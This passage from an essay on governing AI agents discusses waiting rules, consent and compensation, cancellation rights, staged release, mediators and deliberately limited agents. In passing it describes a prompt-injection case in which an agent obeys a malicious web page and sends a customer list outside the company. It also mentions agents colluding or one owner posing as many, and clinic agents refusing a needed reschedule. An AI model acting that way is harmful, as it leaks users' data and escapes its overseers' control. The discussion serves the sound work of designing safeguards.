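None of these rules binds a company in another country. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company that lost all that help for 90 days would make only about 45 days' worth of its usual progress, so four such waits would use up a six-month lead. The real loss should be smaller, because the company could still use its older models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to slow China down.

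### Consent or compensation

Waiting helps only if somebody can still repair the damage afterwards. When an agent is about to destroy something irreplaceable, any objection has to come before the agent acts. In Scharpf and Mohr's simulation, partisans needed a rule against making anyone else worse off without their consent. Software could apply such a rule to agents by holding back each step until the affected people's agents had agreed to it or accepted payment.

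Requiring every party to accept a proposal can cause deadlock, though agents could get through it more easily than ministries can. If one of twelve parties with unrelated interests makes a random proposal, and each of the others is as likely to accept it as reject it, the chance that all eleven accept is 1 in 2,048. Twelve ministries that together made one proposal a week would wait about 39 years for a success on average, while twelve agents that made one a second would wait about 34 minutes, provided they didn't run out of new proposals. But each extra party doubles the wait, so thirty agents would wait about 17 years even at one proposal a second.

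A veto can also waste shared resources. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, the group usually achieved more when agents cancelled other users' computing jobs, and a veto without compensation would have prevented those gains. With compensation, an agent with a 50-point job could have offered the owner of a 10-point job first place in the next night's queue.

A rule that protected every interest would be absurd, because a bakery could refuse consent to a competitor's price cut to avoid losing customers, and bread would stay expensive. The law would then enforce the high prices that some pricing agents reach by themselves. Somebody therefore has to decide that a demolished house counts as a harm and a lost customer doesn't. A legislature or court can decide this in general terms and leave the bargaining to the parties, but the decision is still central.

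A platform could enforce the rule on its own servers but not on a factory upstream in another country. A party that ignored the rule could gain at the expense of those that followed it. The others could refuse to deal with that party, but this would work only if it needed them.

### Undoing what an agent did

People who shop online in the European Union can cancel most purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. A similar rule could keep any deal an agent makes open to cancellation until its principal has had, say, an hour to look at it.

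If agents could cancel deals, they would be tempted to reserve ten hotel rooms and keep one, leaving other travellers to find the hotels full. A small fee would discourage this. Chains of deals are a harder problem. If an agent sells a pallet of rice by mistake and other agents resell it twenty times within a minute, cancelling the first sale disrupts all the later ones. After the flash crash, exchanges could cancel trades because nobody had yet done much with the shares. The right to cancel would be hardest to grant where goods change hands fastest, which is probably also where mistakes accumulate fastest.

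Companies can also release an agent in stages. Suppose an agent will do a million tasks a day and makes a harmful mistake in one task in 10,000. If the company starts with 1% of the tasks, it has a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once within three days. On average, the mistake harms three people in that time, compared with 300 if the company had released the agent fully. Staged release helps less with harms that take 18 months to appear, like the lender's bad loans. It can also miss harms that come from crowding, because a few cars never overload the charging points.

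To correct a harm, people need to know which step caused it. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, recommends limits on what each agent may access, records of where its information came from, and audit trails. If these records also name the person or organization the agent acts for, the injured party knows whom to ask for compensation. A bank could enforce this practice without any central authority by refusing to deal with agents that don't carry such a record, but that wouldn't work against an intruder.

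Records also have limits. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach for weeks before it found them among billions of runs. A perfect log of the two Amazon booksellers' programs would have shown each following a reasonable rule, and neither owner would have looked much to blame.

Naming a responsible person in advance can help more, as when Srinivasan and colleagues gave one programmer authority over safety and had the manager write down the requirements. Legal liability similarly assigns responsibility between companies. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety law. Liability preserves mutual adjustment because each company decides for itself how to avoid having to pay. It is much less effective against harm that is too large for the company to pay for, or so widely spread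 that nobody sues.

### Mediators

Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* looks at an earlier stage, when people decide which agent to send. In one hypothetical example, two firms negotiate a contract through agents. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and firm 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but gives firm 2 a larger share of the gains. The table shows three of the eight possible results, after costs.

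| Choices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Left alone, the firms choose cheap models with the tool. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, but either could then gain by switching to a cheap model. If a platform banned the tool, the firms would reach the highest total in the table. But firm 2 would lose 0.05, so under a consent rule firm 1 would have to give it at least that much of its 0.72 gain.

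A mediator can also influence firms by promising payments it won't have to make. In another example, two firms must each choose ordinary language or a fixed structure for their agents' messages. If both pick language, firm 1 gets 5 points and firm 2 gets 3. If both pick the structure, firm 1 gets 3 and firm 2 gets 5. If they pick differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises 8 points to any firm that picks language when the other doesn't. Language is now the best choice for each firm, whatever the other does, so both pick it and the mediator pays nothing.

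The mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both firms. Each would follow the advice because it expected the other to, and each would average 4 points. This option comes closest to Lindblom's idea because the firms remain free to ignore the mediator, whereas a ban on a tool is central control over one decision. But the advice is of little use to a firm whose partner hasn't joined. Payments also require somebody who can charge the participants, and open-source systems often have nobody who can. A platform that acts as mediator may prefer the result that suits its own interests.

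### Teaching agents a community's norms

Most groups keep order without a mediator because their members disapprove of the same things. In 2012 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled how this works. People avoid behaviour that others will punish, even if only by criticising them or refusing to deal with them. The punishment has to be predictable, so the group needs a common source of judgements about what is wrong. In a small band this can be custom, and in a large society it is usually legislatures and courts.

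An agent that took part would have to notice disapproval, work out which act had caused it, and behave differently next time. It would also need a body that issued judgements it could read and answered as fast as it worked. The clinic agents that wouldn't move a routine appointment for an urgent patient might have asked such a body whether moving it was allowed.

This would keep much of the mutual adjustment, because the agents would do the punishing and only the judgements would come from a centre. The evidence is about people, such as merchants who stopped trading with anyone known to break contracts, and agents would punish much faster. If 10,000 agents refused to deal with a shop within a minute of a mistaken ruling, the shop could be ruined before its owner appealed. Countries whose institutions judge differently would teach their agents different norms.

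### Agents with deliberate limits

Hyland and colleagues would limit what each agent can do and build large systems out of many narrow agents whose interactions people can follow. A company's assistant, for example, shouldn't combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted web pages and freedom to send messages outside the company. An agent with all three could follow instructions on a malicious web page and send the customer list to a stranger. If each power goes to a different agent, a person or a program can check what passes between them.

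They admit that such systems do less with the same amount of computing but think the tradeoff is well worth it. Their case rests largely on comparisons with cells, firms and scientific communities. In the sepsis experiments, teams of agents missed more cases than a single agent did, which suggests that dividing the work can itself be dangerous. The agent that hands out the tasks must have limits too, or it will become the all-powerful agent the design was meant to avoid.

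If one company designs all the parts, the arrangement is closer to the delegation that Lindblom distinguished from mutual adjustment. If the parts belong to different owners, it is closer to mutual adjustment, but the owners may collude, or one owner may pose as many to win a vote. A company can adopt the limits for its own safety without an authority imposing them, but it then has to compete with rivals whose agents get more done without such limits.

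### The case against slowing down

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI research brings forward a treatment that would save 500 lives a day, and a waiting rule delays it by 60 days, 30,000 people die who would have lived. They can't object, because nobody will ever know who they were. A single catastrophe could kill far more people, but its probability is disputed.

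Rules that slow adjustment also help whoever ignores them. An attacker who can exploit a flaw within hours gains if the defender's agent has to wait for a person to approve each repair. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14-day wait, which avoids most of this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as security work. That can be hard because finding a model's weaknesses and making it stronger can involve much of the same research.

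In some systems, a delay would cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. If a power station waited for permission to raise its output after another station failed, it would help cause a blackout. The case for slower steps is strongest where feedback takes much longer than the steps do, as with bad loans or a new model's hidden faults, and weakest where the effects show at once.

The rules will sometimes be wrong too, and Kolt and colleagues want them to change as regulators learn. They point out that the main AI frameworks allow revision but don't specify what information should prompt it. A law that sets a waiting period could easily specify this. For example, the wait could get longer whenever testers find a serious fault in its last two weeks, and shorter after several models in a row have shown none.
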